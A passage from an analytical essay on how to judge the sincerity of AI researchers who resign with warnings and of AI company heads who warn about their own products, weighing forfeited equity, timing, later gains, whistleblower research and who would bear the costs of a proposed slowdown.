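Kokotajlo could also have signed, kept the units, and criticised OpenAI anyway. Friends could argue that the company would hardly dare to sue him. He called this a very strong argument and guessed that many others had accepted it. An employee who thought OpenAI was bluffing could have signed and spoken out at little risk. Kokotajlo's refusal suggests that he took the threat seriously, or that he was unwilling to make a promise he meant to break. If the second explanation is right, we learn more about his honesty than about his forecast, though evidence of honesty is also of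 some use to a listener.

Kokotajlo said some of his friends signed on their last day without reading the whole document. If one of them had forgotten to return it and OpenAI had cancelled his units, that friend might have lost as much as Kokotajlo stood to lose, but the loss would have been no evidence of what he believed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, gave up less money, but his loss was more certain. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, shortly before his first equity was due to vest. The company said that he had leaked information, while he says that it was punishing him for taking a memo about poor security to the board. According to thezvi, OpenAI offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit documents, and he declined. He had little reason to hope that OpenAI would relent, since it only had to withhold equity it had offered, not cancel equity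 that had vested. Kokotajlo believes that Aschenbrenner never received the equity. Aschenbrenner didn't choose to be fired, so the dismissal is no evidence of his beliefs, but turning down the offer is.

Kokotajlo's success has made the same refusal weaker evidence today, because OpenAI has publicly promised not to cancel vested units and an employee who refuses to sign has much less to fear. The reimbursement that simeon_c proposed would have a similar effect. It would probably encourage more researchers to keep their freedom to speak, as intended, but some of the additional researchers would refuse to sign because it no longer cost them anything.

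### Jacob Coxon's two months

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic four months into its six-month vesting cliff. Nobody threatened to take anything away from him, so the relevant figure is how much more he gave up by leaving then than he would have at another time.

Everyone who resigns gives up future pay, but they also stop doing the work and can sell their time to someone else. A person who leaves just before the first vesting date also gives up pay for work already done. In an invented example, a researcher's shares vest at a rate of $400,000 a year, with the first six months' worth vesting all at once at the end of that period. If she leaves after four months, she loses $200,000 that two more months of work would have brought her, about three times the $67,000 in shares that two months normally earn. If she leaves the day after the shares vest, she keeps the $200,000 and gives up only pay that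 she has not yet earned.

This makes the timing more informative than the resignation. Someone who was bored or had a better offer would normally wait two months, or ask the new employer to make up the loss. Someone who wanted to be famous would probably wait too. Axios contrasted Coxon with earlier researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably collected their shares. Those researchers gave up future pay, possibly a great deal of it, but had no such reason to wait.

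A company can remove this cost by changing its rules. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI shortened its minimum vesting period from the industry's usual 12 months to six in April 2025, then told staff in December that it was dropping the minimum. If Coxon had joined OpenAI in 2026 and resigned after four months for the same reasons, he might have left with some shares, and listeners would have had less evidence of his worry even though he was just as worried.

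Coxon has not said publicly how many Anthropic shares he was due. Every 10,000 shares would have been worth $830,000 at the $83 price that Anthropic (2026) set on 18 November, a week or two after his first shares would have vested. Options would have been worth less because he would have had to buy the shares, probably at a far higher price than early staff, since he was hired in 2026. In September he knew that the company was preparing to list, but he couldn't have known the November price.

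It is also unclear what share of his wealth this was, because he kept the equity from his earlier job at OpenAI and hasn't disclosed its value either. He worked there for more than two years, and OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so he may hold several million dollars' worth. If he kept $5 million and gave up $500,000, he lost about 9% of his holdings, compared with the 85% that Kokotajlo risked.

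Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true of Anthropic, but if talk of dangerously powerful AI raises the value of AI companies, his OpenAI shares gain too. Robert Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, pressed him on this at a university event in November. According to NDTV, Coxon replied, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." He accepted that giving up the shares would help him claim the moral high ground, and said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. When Reich kept going, Coxon suggested that Reich could stop asking. Reich called this a dodge, and Coxon agreed.

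The exchange embarrassed him, but it makes his earlier sacrifice better evidence in one respect. A man who doesn't care about money loses little by giving up shares. Coxon cheerfully admits that he does care about it, so giving up the Anthropic shares was probably a real loss to him. On the other hand, Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that the financial cost barely entered into his decision, given the scale of his concerns. A person with a strong belief would say that, but so would someone who already owned far more or had decided in a hurry. If he barely considered the cost, giving up the shares is weaker evidence of his sincerity, because a cost can deter non-believers only if they think about it.

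Coxon may have resigned in a hurry, since he had moved from training models to safety research only a week earlier. At Stanford he said, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving", because he might have had more influence by staying to work on safety, and he didn't rule out going back. He can doubt that resigning was useful and still be as afraid of AI as he was in September. But if he returns to an AI company, he will presumably receive a new grant of shares, and his resignation will have cost him the difference between the two grants and some months of pay. If he already thought in September that he could return, he expected to give up less than someone who thought he was leaving the industry for good.

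### How the forecast changes the price

The amounts so far are market values, or guesses at them. The shares are worth less to someone who expects a catastrophe and more to someone who expects powerful AI, and many people who warn about AI expect both.

Suppose a researcher owns $2 million of shares that he can't yet sell and would lose by resigning. He expects them to grow fivefold, to $10 million, unless a catastrophe kills everyone, which he thinks has a 50% chance of happening. The shares are then worth $5 million to him in expectation. A colleague who expects neither the growth nor the catastrophe values the same shares at $2 million. By their own estimates, the researcher gives up two and a half times as much by resigning as his colleague would, even after allowing for the chance of catastrophe.

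To find the expected value for other beliefs, multiply the $2 million by the expected growth and by the chance of avoiding catastrophe:

| Chance of catastrophe | Shares keep their value | Shares double | Shares grow fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.8 million | $3.6 million | $9 million |
| 50% | $1 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| 80% | $0.4 million | $0.8 million | $2 million |
| 90% | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | $1 million |

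According to the table, the objection that money means nothing to someone who thinks the world is ending holds only for a person who expects little growth or is nearly certain of disaster. With fivefold growth, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 80% before the shares are worth less to the researcher than to his colleague. The same arithmetic explains how Coxon can sincerely fear what OpenAI is building and still want to keep his OpenAI shares. If the disaster doesn't happen, they may be worth a great deal, and selling them wouldn't make anyone safer.

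Expected dollars may overstate what a researcher gave up, because the tenth million is less useful than the first. Kokotajlo thought that some "crazy superintelligent transformation" would probably come by the end of the decade, and asked himself whether he would want the extra money afterward. He also said that he had "plenty of money now" and that the equity made almost no difference to his family's standard of living, although he had probably kept it by the time he said this.

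Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. Take a family with $350,000 apart from the shares, roughly the proportions that Kokotajlo described. If the shares stay at $2 million, as the sceptic expects, keeping them multiplies the family's wealth by nearly 7, or about 2.7 doublings. If they grow to $10 million, as the believer expects, keeping them multiplies it by 29, or about 4.9 doublings, but a 50% chance of catastrophe halves that to 2.4. On this assumption the shares are worth slightly less to the believer than to the sceptic, although they are worth more to the believer in dollars. For a family that already has $5 million, the shares are worth about 0.8 of a doubling to the believer and 0.5 to the sceptic, so the believer gives up more by leaving. Whether a forecast makes leaving a larger or smaller sacrifice can therefore depend on how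 rich the person already is.

The value of the equity to him also depends on what he would do with the money. If he can sell his shares straight away, he can spend the proceeds before any catastrophe, so his forecast lowers their value much less. He might also want to spend the money on preventing the catastrophe, in which case a higher chance of disaster can make it more valuable to him. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader asked whether Kokotajlo's freedom to speak could do more good than he could have done by giving the equity away.

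Kokotajlo's forecast made the money matter less to him, so he gave up less by refusing than a non-believer would have, as Spence's model requires. A researcher who expects his shares to grow fivefold may instead lose more by leaving than a non-believer would. The believer in the earlier example gave up shares worth £2 million for relief, attention and job offers worth £2.5 million. If he had valued the shares at £5 million, he would have stayed. Believers who expect such growth will resign less often, and those who do resign must have a reason worth more than £5 million to them, such as fear, conscience or conflict with a manager. To judge such a sacrifice, a listener has to consider what the speaker thought the shares would be worth in five years, as well as how likely he thought the disaster was.

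## Checking what a resignation was about and what it brought

However much a researcher loses by resigning, the loss is evidence only of the belief that made him resign. Suppose a chemist quits a pesticide factory in protest. He might have had any of these reasons:

- *A forecast of events.* He expects the main storage tank to burst within five years.
- *A judgement of the employer's conduct.* His managers skip inspections and sign the forms anyway.
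- *An objection of principle.* He thinks nobody should make pesticide next to a school, however sound the tank is.

Only the first is a prediction. The skipped inspections make a burst more likely, but a listener has to work out by how much. He has seen the inspection forms himself, though, so, as with a confession, his word about them deserves more trust than his forecast. His objection of principle, like Anna's to her company's work, is little evidence of how likely a burst is.

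People who leave AI companies often mix these reasons, and the press tends to pick the most alarming one. Coxon's case is mixed too, and even his complaint about conduct was mostly a forecast. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

### Six departures in the leavers' own words

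Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in spring 2023. The New York Times broke the news, and the same day Hinton objected on Twitter that its article implied he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had acted very responsibly. By his own account, then, he did not resign over Google's conduct. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but that May he forecast five to 20 years, without much confidence.

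Hinton gave his better-known estimate after he resigned. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20%. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* repeats the percentages but omits the three decades. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within ten years was "not unreasonable", according to the British magazine Prospect. He was therefore treating a similar risk as plausible in a third of the time. His resignation is evidence of what he believed in 2023. Leaving Google made it easier for him to state the later figures, but he gave up nothing more to do so.

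Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team was trying to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. On 17 May he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He called building smarter-than-human machines inherently dangerous, but gave no date or probability. Nearly all of this is his judgement of OpenAI's conduct, and he knew directly what resources his team had received. He posted it while OpenAI's threat to cancel the equity of departing critics still stood. His post is good evidence that OpenAI neglected safety work, but only indirect evidence about what AI will do.

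The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus* covered Leike's statement within hours. The "exodus" also included his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, who had written on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Sutskever's farewell is cheap talk, but anyone who counts departures as warnings has to include his, even though he predicted a good outcome.

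Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, posted his resignation letter on 9 February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes it at length. Sharma wrote, "I've achieved what I wanted to here," and said the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons, but from a whole series of interconnected crises". He predicted no particular event. His reasons concerned integrity and the kind of life he wanted, so they are closest to the objection of principle.

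Sharma also wrote that he had seen constant pressure to set aside what matters most, in himself, in the company and in society. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) described these as pressures on the safety team, which turns a remark about human weakness into a complaint about his employer.

Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced in a New York Times essay that she had resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had "deep reservations" about its advertising strategy. She argued that advertising based on what people confide in chatbots could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) attributes this potential to "the technology" in a sentence that doesn't mention advertising. Hitzig's conditional forecast was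 about manipulation, and a reader could share it while thinking that AI will never endanger anyone's life.

Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) covered Sharma's and Hitzig's departures under a headline quoting Sharma's "world is in peril", although it noted that he hadn't specified why he was leaving. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) acknowledged that the reasons varied but summed them up as "ethical concerns". That summary is accurate, but it obscures the fact that neither Sharma nor Hitzig forecast an AI catastrophe.

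Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic in roughly early September 2026, at about the same time as Coxon, and explained why on 1 December in an open letter to his former colleagues. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, says he left partly because he was no longer sure that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He thought that the company kept pushing AI forward largely because it didn't trust anyone else to lead, and that this distrust might be making AI less safe. He made no prediction about AI. He had also become less suspicious of OpenAI, because he now thought he had been too prejudiced against Altman. The headline mentions only the advice that Amodei and Altman should sit down and talk.

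Zarkesh's letter is also weaker evidence of his motives because he wrote it three months after he left. By then, he had talked to hundreds of people in AI and the media, and those conversations had convinced him that he was right to leave.

Vie McCoy's resignation from OpenAI, announced on X in early December, came with the plainest forecast of the six. McCoy wrote that people might end up "ruled over by machines (of loving grace)" and added, "Think: p(zoo) rather than p(doom)." (*P(doom)* is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The Intellectualist (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines*, fairly explained that this meant humanity might survive and even prosper but lose the ability to govern itself. Amar Ujala's Hindi-language report, *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा*, says McCoy doesn't consider extinction the most likely outcome,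 so a tally of insiders who expect AI to kill everyone should leave McCoy out. It also says McCoy had come to feel that working at OpenAI wasn't helping to prevent the outcome McCoy fears. Although "p(zoo)" suggests a probability, neither report gives a number or a date.

### What they went on to

A gain after leaving weakens a resignation as evidence if it would also have tempted someone who didn't believe the forecast. Suppose two researchers resign with the same warning and each receives £300,000, one as an advance for a memoir and the other as a grant he must spend on research into the danger he described. A non-believer would want the memoir money as much as anyone, but the grant would appeal to him less because he would have to spend years on a problem he considers imaginary. Some non-believers would take the grant anyway for the salary, but the prospect of it probably tempts fewer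 of them to resign than the prospect of a memoir advance.

Two kinds of gain don't count against the speaker. One is a gain he couldn't have foreseen, just as an unforeseen loss is no evidence in his favour. Kokotajlo expected a small news story in 2024, so the fame that *AI 2027* brought him a year later can't have been much of a motive. The other is a gain he would also have had by leaving quietly. The last column of the table gives a judgement for each of the six.

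| Person | What came next | Would a quiet exit have brought it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Interviews and speeches about AI risk | Partly, since he was already eminent |
| Leike | Similar research at Anthropic | Probably |
| Sharma | Plans for poetry, coaching and a move to Britain | Yes |
| Hitzig | A prominent newspaper essay | No |
| Zarkesh | Conversations across the industry, then press coverage | The conversations, probably |
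| McCoy | Full-time work on a new project, Coevolution | The project, but less attention for it |

Sharma's case is the simplest. He wrote that he would be "letting myself become invisible for a period of time", which suggests he wasn't seeking fame. This makes him more credible, but only about his wish for a different life.

Leike's next job looks more suspicious, but it is only a minor reason to doubt what he said about OpenAI. On 28 May 2024, eleven days after publicly criticising OpenAI, he announced that he was joining Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful company. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that week that distrust of Altman and OpenAI might be helping Anthropic attract researchers. Leike's criticism therefore served his next employer. But John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic that August without criticising OpenAI, so researchers of that standing didn't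 need to denounce OpenAI for Anthropic to hire them.

Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic limits what his resignation can support. Someone who thought that nobody could build such machines without disaster would be unlikely to join another company building them. His move fits the belief that the work is dangerous and that some companies do it more carefully than others. People also move between these companies so often that a move alone is little evidence of fear. Alberto points out in *The Singularity Paradox* that Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, went from Anthropic to OpenAI, and that Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to found start-ups.

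McCoy's move to Coevolution is harder to judge. Amar Ujala describes it as a campaign for humans and AI to advance together, with plans for AI models that use brain signals to make people more capable. Its first conference opened in San Francisco on 4 December, the day news of the resignation began to spread, and McCoy said the response to the conference had prompted the decision to leave. A cynic would say that McCoy wanted to run Coevolution and used the warning to advertise it. A project that offers to strengthen people does benefit if people think they are about to become powerless.

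But someone who sincerely feared that outcome would do much the same thing. And a researcher with no such fear who simply wanted to start a neurotechnology project could have left OpenAI on friendly terms and raised money for it, perhaps more easily. The finances are mostly unknown. McCoy still had to build a team and had announced no product, so at first McCoy was giving up a well-paid job for an uncertain one, though probably keeping any vested equity. The resignation is strong evidence that McCoy believes in the project and somewhat weaker evidence that McCoy believes the forecast. A listener would learn more from knowing whether backers had promised money before the announcement, and on what terms.

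The post on X is better evidence of what McCoy believed in December than any later repetition will be. Once someone's income and standing depend on other people finding a forecast plausible, they can repeat it without sacrifice but would put both at risk by abandoning it. The same applies to anyone whose grant or new organisation exists because of the danger they warned about, including Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting non-profit.

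### What whistleblowers lose and gain elsewhere

Economists have studied these incentives more closely in corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, drawn mainly from shareholder lawsuits, and traced who had brought each one to light. Employees accounted for 17%, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market, for 7%.

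In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost significant responsibilities as a result of coming forward. Dyck and his colleagues called it surprising that any employees talked at all. They also found little sign that a better reputation compensated people for speaking out, except for journalists who broke very large stories.

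Money did motivate employees. Under an American law on defrauding the government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, usually 15 to 30%. These rewards are much more available in healthcare than in most industries because the government buys so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those elsewhere, though other differences between the industries may explain part of the gap. In cases where employees received a reward, it averaged over $46 million. Dyck and his colleagues found no evidence that the stronger incentive in healthcare produced more frivolous suits.

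A whistleblower can profit and still be reliable. But the reward depends on the accusation holding up, because the money comes only after a court ruling or a settlement. Nobody checks a forecast about 2030 before paying for the book or the speech, so a false alarm can earn as much as a true one. An employee can also see fraud in the accounts, so an accusation of fraud is much more like Leike's complaint about computing power than Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction.

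The 82% also isn't a guide to how often whistleblowers are right, because the sample starts from cases that became serious public allegations and leaves out employees who complained about something that turned out to be innocent. Most of the people in the sample were punished after speaking, whereas researchers who resign from AI companies have usually spoken as they left, when the employer could no longer demote them, and many have found other work easily.

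### Departures that only look like protests

Someone who has already decided to leave gives up little more by adding a warning. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, and he told interviewers that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Sharma felt that he had finished what he came to do. Neither man hid this, and it doesn't suggest that their stated worries were false. But, as with Clara's unvested shares, the lost salary isn't evidence of sincerity if the person would have left that year anyway. The only evidence is then what the warning itself put at risk, such as friendships or a future job in the industry.

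The timing of a resignation is also weaker evidence of sincerity once the employee's equity has vested. Hinton had spent ten years at Google after it bought his small company for $44 million. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, had been there for more than six years when he resigned in October 2024, writing that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". Most of their equity had presumably vested by the time they spoke, so the timing, unlike Coxon's, adds no evidence of their sincerity. It isn't evidence against them either, since a worried employee has good reason to collect pay he has already earned.

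Brundage's case also shows how readily commentators read a protest into a resignation. Obsolete's *End of an Era* suggested that the timing might be related to OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Brundage himself said that he wanted more independence to publish, that OpenAI had offered to support his next work, and that its leaders wouldn't find his statement about readiness controversial. OpenAI was also disbanding his team, so his job was about to change anyway. If he was right about how its leaders would see the statement, he risked very little by making it.

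A dismissal is the hardest case, because both sides have a motive to misdescribe it. A researcher fired for poor work can say afterwards that the company was punishing him for his warnings, and a company can describe a punishment as an ordinary dismissal. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and Zvi complained in *AI #190* that it had given no good explanation. Two weeks later, in *AI #192*, he noted interviews with fired OpenAI employees and coverage in the Wall Street Journal. As in Aschenbrenner's case, the dismissal itself is no evidence of belief. The researchers' earlier conduct might be, if they raised objections knowing that they could be fired for it, as many of the employees in the fraud study did. The most useful evidence would therefore be an email or memo written before the dismissal. Someone who first objects in an interview afterwards risks much less, and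 someone who first makes a forecast there risks almost nothing.

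## Judging whether a company's warning goes against its interest

A company head who warns about his own products usually keeps his job, salary and shares, so a listener has no immediate loss to measure, such as a lost grant. Any losses would come later, through the company, if a government regulates it, a victim sues it or a customer leaves. The warning may also make the company money. To compare the gains with the losses, a listener has to consider each part of the warning separately, as O'Connor did with Harris's confession in *Williamson*.

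The head of an AI company might say, "Within five years our systems will outperform every human expert. We may not be able to control them. Other companies are less careful than we are, so governments should make everyone slow down." Each claim could both help and hurt the company.

| Claim | How it could help the company | How it could hurt the company |
|---|---|---|
| Our systems will outperform every expert | Investors pay more for the shares | Workers and voters turn against it |
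| We may not be able to control them | The boast about power sounds more believable | Regulation, lawsuits and lost customers |
| Other companies are less careful | Customers and researchers prefer this one | The public distrusts the whole industry |
| Governments should slow everyone down | Competitors have less chance to catch up | Its own products arrive later |

In most industries, admitting that it might lose control of its product would ruin a company. In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a paper which warns that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and adds that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He finds it absurd that AI companies talk this way. But a risk of fire doesn't make a truck more useful, so Ford's customers would hear only bad news. An AI system that could escape its makers' control would have to be very capable,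 and customers pay for capability.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the boast about power adds £10 billion to a company's value and the admission about control takes away £4 billion. The whole warning raises the company's value by £6 billion, so the company could profit from issuing it without believing any of it. But it would gain more by making the boast and leaving out the admission. Including the admission anyway is therefore evidence of sincerity, unless investors would not have believed the boast without it. Much of the dispute about AI companies' motives depends on how much, if at all, talk of danger makes the claims about power more convincing.

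### The case that warnings are good for business

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word *criti-hype* for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype," as Jacobin quotes him. Critics can produce it without any help from the company. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* recalls Joseph Bernstein's argument that widespread fear that disinformation on Facebook had decided elections supported the company's sales pitch. He reasoned that an advertiser who believes Facebook can change how people vote will also believe it can change what they buy. Brian Merchant later argued similarly that OpenAI had no need to worry about frightening customers because it was selling fearsome power.

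Several writers applied the idea to the warnings of autumn 2026. Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks that such warnings help to sell the technology whether or not the speakers intend it. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, he joked that an AI able to wipe out civilisation could surely handle some work emails. Seymour, in Jacobin, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. So both writers object to the warnings' effect without disputing the speakers' sincerity.

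Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, attacked the companies' motives in a post on 13 September. According to Vanguardia's Spanish-language report *Crisis de gigantes en IA es 'pura exageración y palabrería'*, he wrote that companies need hype to sell shares, and that "we're so great it could be dangerous" is hype. He also argued that language models are not AI and will never become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down. In his view, a slowdown would protect established companies from competitors who are advancing quickly, and would hide a loss of growth that is coming anyway. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* identifies these competitors as Chinese and open-source developers.

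Seymour mainly argues that companies use the danger of AI to justify building it: "The risk is the justification." In his paraphrase of their reasoning, unscrupulous companies will carry on if conscientious ones stop, so fear of AI becomes a reason to build it quickly. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his article, he also argues that warnings about unfounded threats divert opposition and regulation from present problems. His examples include employers who use the prospect of automation to hold down wages, data centres that consume water and energy, and criminals who use poorly protected systems for fraud and blackmail.

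A reputation for worrying about safety can help a company in other ways. According to the website The State of AI, this reputation drew Coxon to Anthropic. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei says that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. A company gains customers if it persuades them that models are hard to control and that it controls them better than its competitors do.

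The evidence that warning of danger helps AI companies commercially is weaker than these writers suggest. Serazio himself studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. Companies' advertisements show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. Companies may have one message for consumers and another for investors, but Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the *Los Angeles Times* that small investors had every reason to question Anthropic's prospects, because misbehaving models might stop it from growing. And if warnings reliably raised valuations, more company heads would issue them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang of Nvidia both opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Huang called Coxon's comments untrue.

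Burry has a financial interest of his own. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Anthropic's IPO Filing Changes Nothing* reports that he holds put options, which pay him if AI-related shares fall, and that he called for markets to "tank hard" and prevent both companies from listing. His options are good evidence that he expects prices to fall, but not of what Amodei believes. In October Burry wrote that the technology was improving and that this had nothing to do with his bet. His case against the shares is about things like debt and chip demand, and could be right even if every warning about AI were sincere.

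### Warnings older than the companies

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to the cynics on Astral Codex Ten. He described three stories, in which the companies hype their products, distract the public from nearer harms, or frighten governments into letting only a few large companies build AI, and he called all of them "clearly false". One of his arguments is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, which depends partly on who answers surveys. Another is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote:

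- *Dario Amodei* took part in a 62-page debate about superintelligence, dated 27 October 2013, when he did not work in technology at all. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast he feared an "arms race" in which companies neglected safety.
- *Elon Musk*, who now runs an AI company, said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon" and favoured government oversight. He later agreed to give $10 million to AI safety.
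- *Sam Altman* wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

*For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) supports Alexander on the dates. Just over a decade ago, when the technology barely existed for the public, O'Connell spent months with people who were convinced that AI would probably destroy humanity without specific safeguards. He didn't believe them then, and he has no reason to help AI companies, since Anthropic still owes him several thousand dollars from a settlement with authors over its use of their books.

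Some of these statements are stronger evidence than others. Amodei had nothing to sell in 2013, so his part in the debate is very hard to explain as marketing. Musk backed his words with money, though he could easily afford it. Altman's case is the weakest, because he may already have been thinking about starting an AI company. In the same text he asked governments to regulate in a way that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and anyone planning to enter the field would probably consider himself one of the good guys.

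Together they refute the claim that company heads invented the danger to sell shares. But company heads may have always believed in the danger and talk about it more when doing so is profitable. Alexander agrees that the warnings have recently become more dire. Anthropic submitted a draft registration for its share sale on 1 June 2026, three months before Amodei's essay, so commercial motives fit the timing. The timing also fits Amodei's explanation in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* in 2025, where he said that he had wanted to speak more forcefully as powerful systems came closer. And the September debate began with Coxon's resignation, which Anthropic presumably didn't plan.

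A person can profit from a warning he has long believed. For example, a plumber who has worried about lead in drinking water for twenty years might start a company that sells filters and advertise that lead pipes are dangerous. His twenty years of worry are evidence that he is sincere, but the advertisements are not, because a filter seller who thought lead was harmless would run the same ones. Similarly, a listener who wants to know whether Amodei believes his warnings should give more weight to the 2013 debate than to the 2026 essay.

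AI companies often grew out of their founders' beliefs about the technology. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. People who thought AI would be extraordinarily powerful were more likely to start AI companies, and also more likely to fear the results. In 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. A person could consistently hold both opinions, though some people call the remark a joke.

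A company's interests might also shape what its leaders believe. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations ordinary people can't understand, and that they now seem to believe it themselves. If this is right, the speaker is sincere, but he believes the forecast partly because it flatters him and makes him rich. Statements he made before he had a financial interest are some protection against this, because the interest can't have produced them. But they are evidence only of what he believed then. Amodei may have had good reasons to worry in 2013, and his present estimate may still be too high or too low because of what has happened to him since.

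Alexander's last argument is that these corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. A company that only wants to look powerful can publish its test results without inviting governments to restrict it. This is a good objection to the idea that executives are planning a campaign of fear, but it is weaker against Serazio, because warnings can help a company without anyone planning it. Suppose that ten founders sincerely tell investors different stories about AI, and that investors give most of their money to the founder with the most dramatic one. A few years later, the most prominent company head is a sincere man whose dramatic story raised money, although nobody designed it to.

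### Who would pay for a slowdown

Amodei's September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed that independent evaluators get deeper access to the leading companies, that companies coordinate to slow down, and that countries make agreements on AI safety. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis supported slowing down. Showing that a speaker would lose something under such proposals isn't enough to show that they go against his interest.

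A brewer with sales of £100 million a year might campaign for a safety inspection that would cost every brewery £1 million a year. The fee would take 1% of his sales but 20% of the sales of a small brewery that sells £5 million a year. If enough small breweries close, he may make more than £1 million in extra profit from their customers. He could then truthfully say that he pays the fee like everyone else, even though the inspection increases his profit overall.

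Alvaro Bedoya, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, argued that the government shouldn't use antitrust law to let large AI companies coordinate in ways that shut out cheaper competitors. Whether a slowdown would do so depends on its terms. A $50 million licence fee for each new model would hardly affect Anthropic but would stop many small developers. A limit on only the most expensive training runs would restrict Anthropic but not small developers. A company head who asks for the limit is much more plausibly speaking against his interest than one who asks for the fee.

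Anthropic has promised to admit the evaluators whatever other companies do, so that part of the proposal burdens Anthropic without directly holding back anyone else. It has made no such promise about slowing down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. This condition is little evidence about sincerity, because someone who only wanted to hold back competitors would attach it, and so would someone who feared a race and thought that stopping alone might give a less careful company the lead.

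Older evidence is more useful here. According to a New Yorker report that Alexander quotes, Amodei hired the lawyer Page Hedley in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley outlined a coalition of AI companies that might eventually work with an international body like NATO. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win. Amodei was then an employee and didn't found Anthropic until four years later, so protecting Anthropic wasn't his original motive for the idea of slowing down together.

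Financial interest can explain almost any position on slowing AI development, so it is a weak reason to doubt the sincerity of a slowdown's supporters in particular. A company in the lead may want to stay there and a company behind may want time to catch up, so both have a reason to support a slowdown. Nvidia has a reason to oppose one, because it would sell fewer chips.

### What the companies have done

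Conduct is usually better evidence than speech because a company gives up more by acting than by speaking. Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the company removed this commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company gives up little by making a pledge it can withdraw, beyond some embarrassment if it does so, and it gives up nothing until the pledge's condition applies. Listeners should therefore give less weight to Anthropic's other promises about future conduct.

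Anthropic's leaders could still believe in the danger after dropping the pledge, if they think a less careful company would overtake them during a pause. But the same reasoning would justify almost anything that kept Anthropic ahead, including whatever was most profitable. An observer can't tell from Anthropic's continued building whether its leaders are frightened, since they would build in either case.

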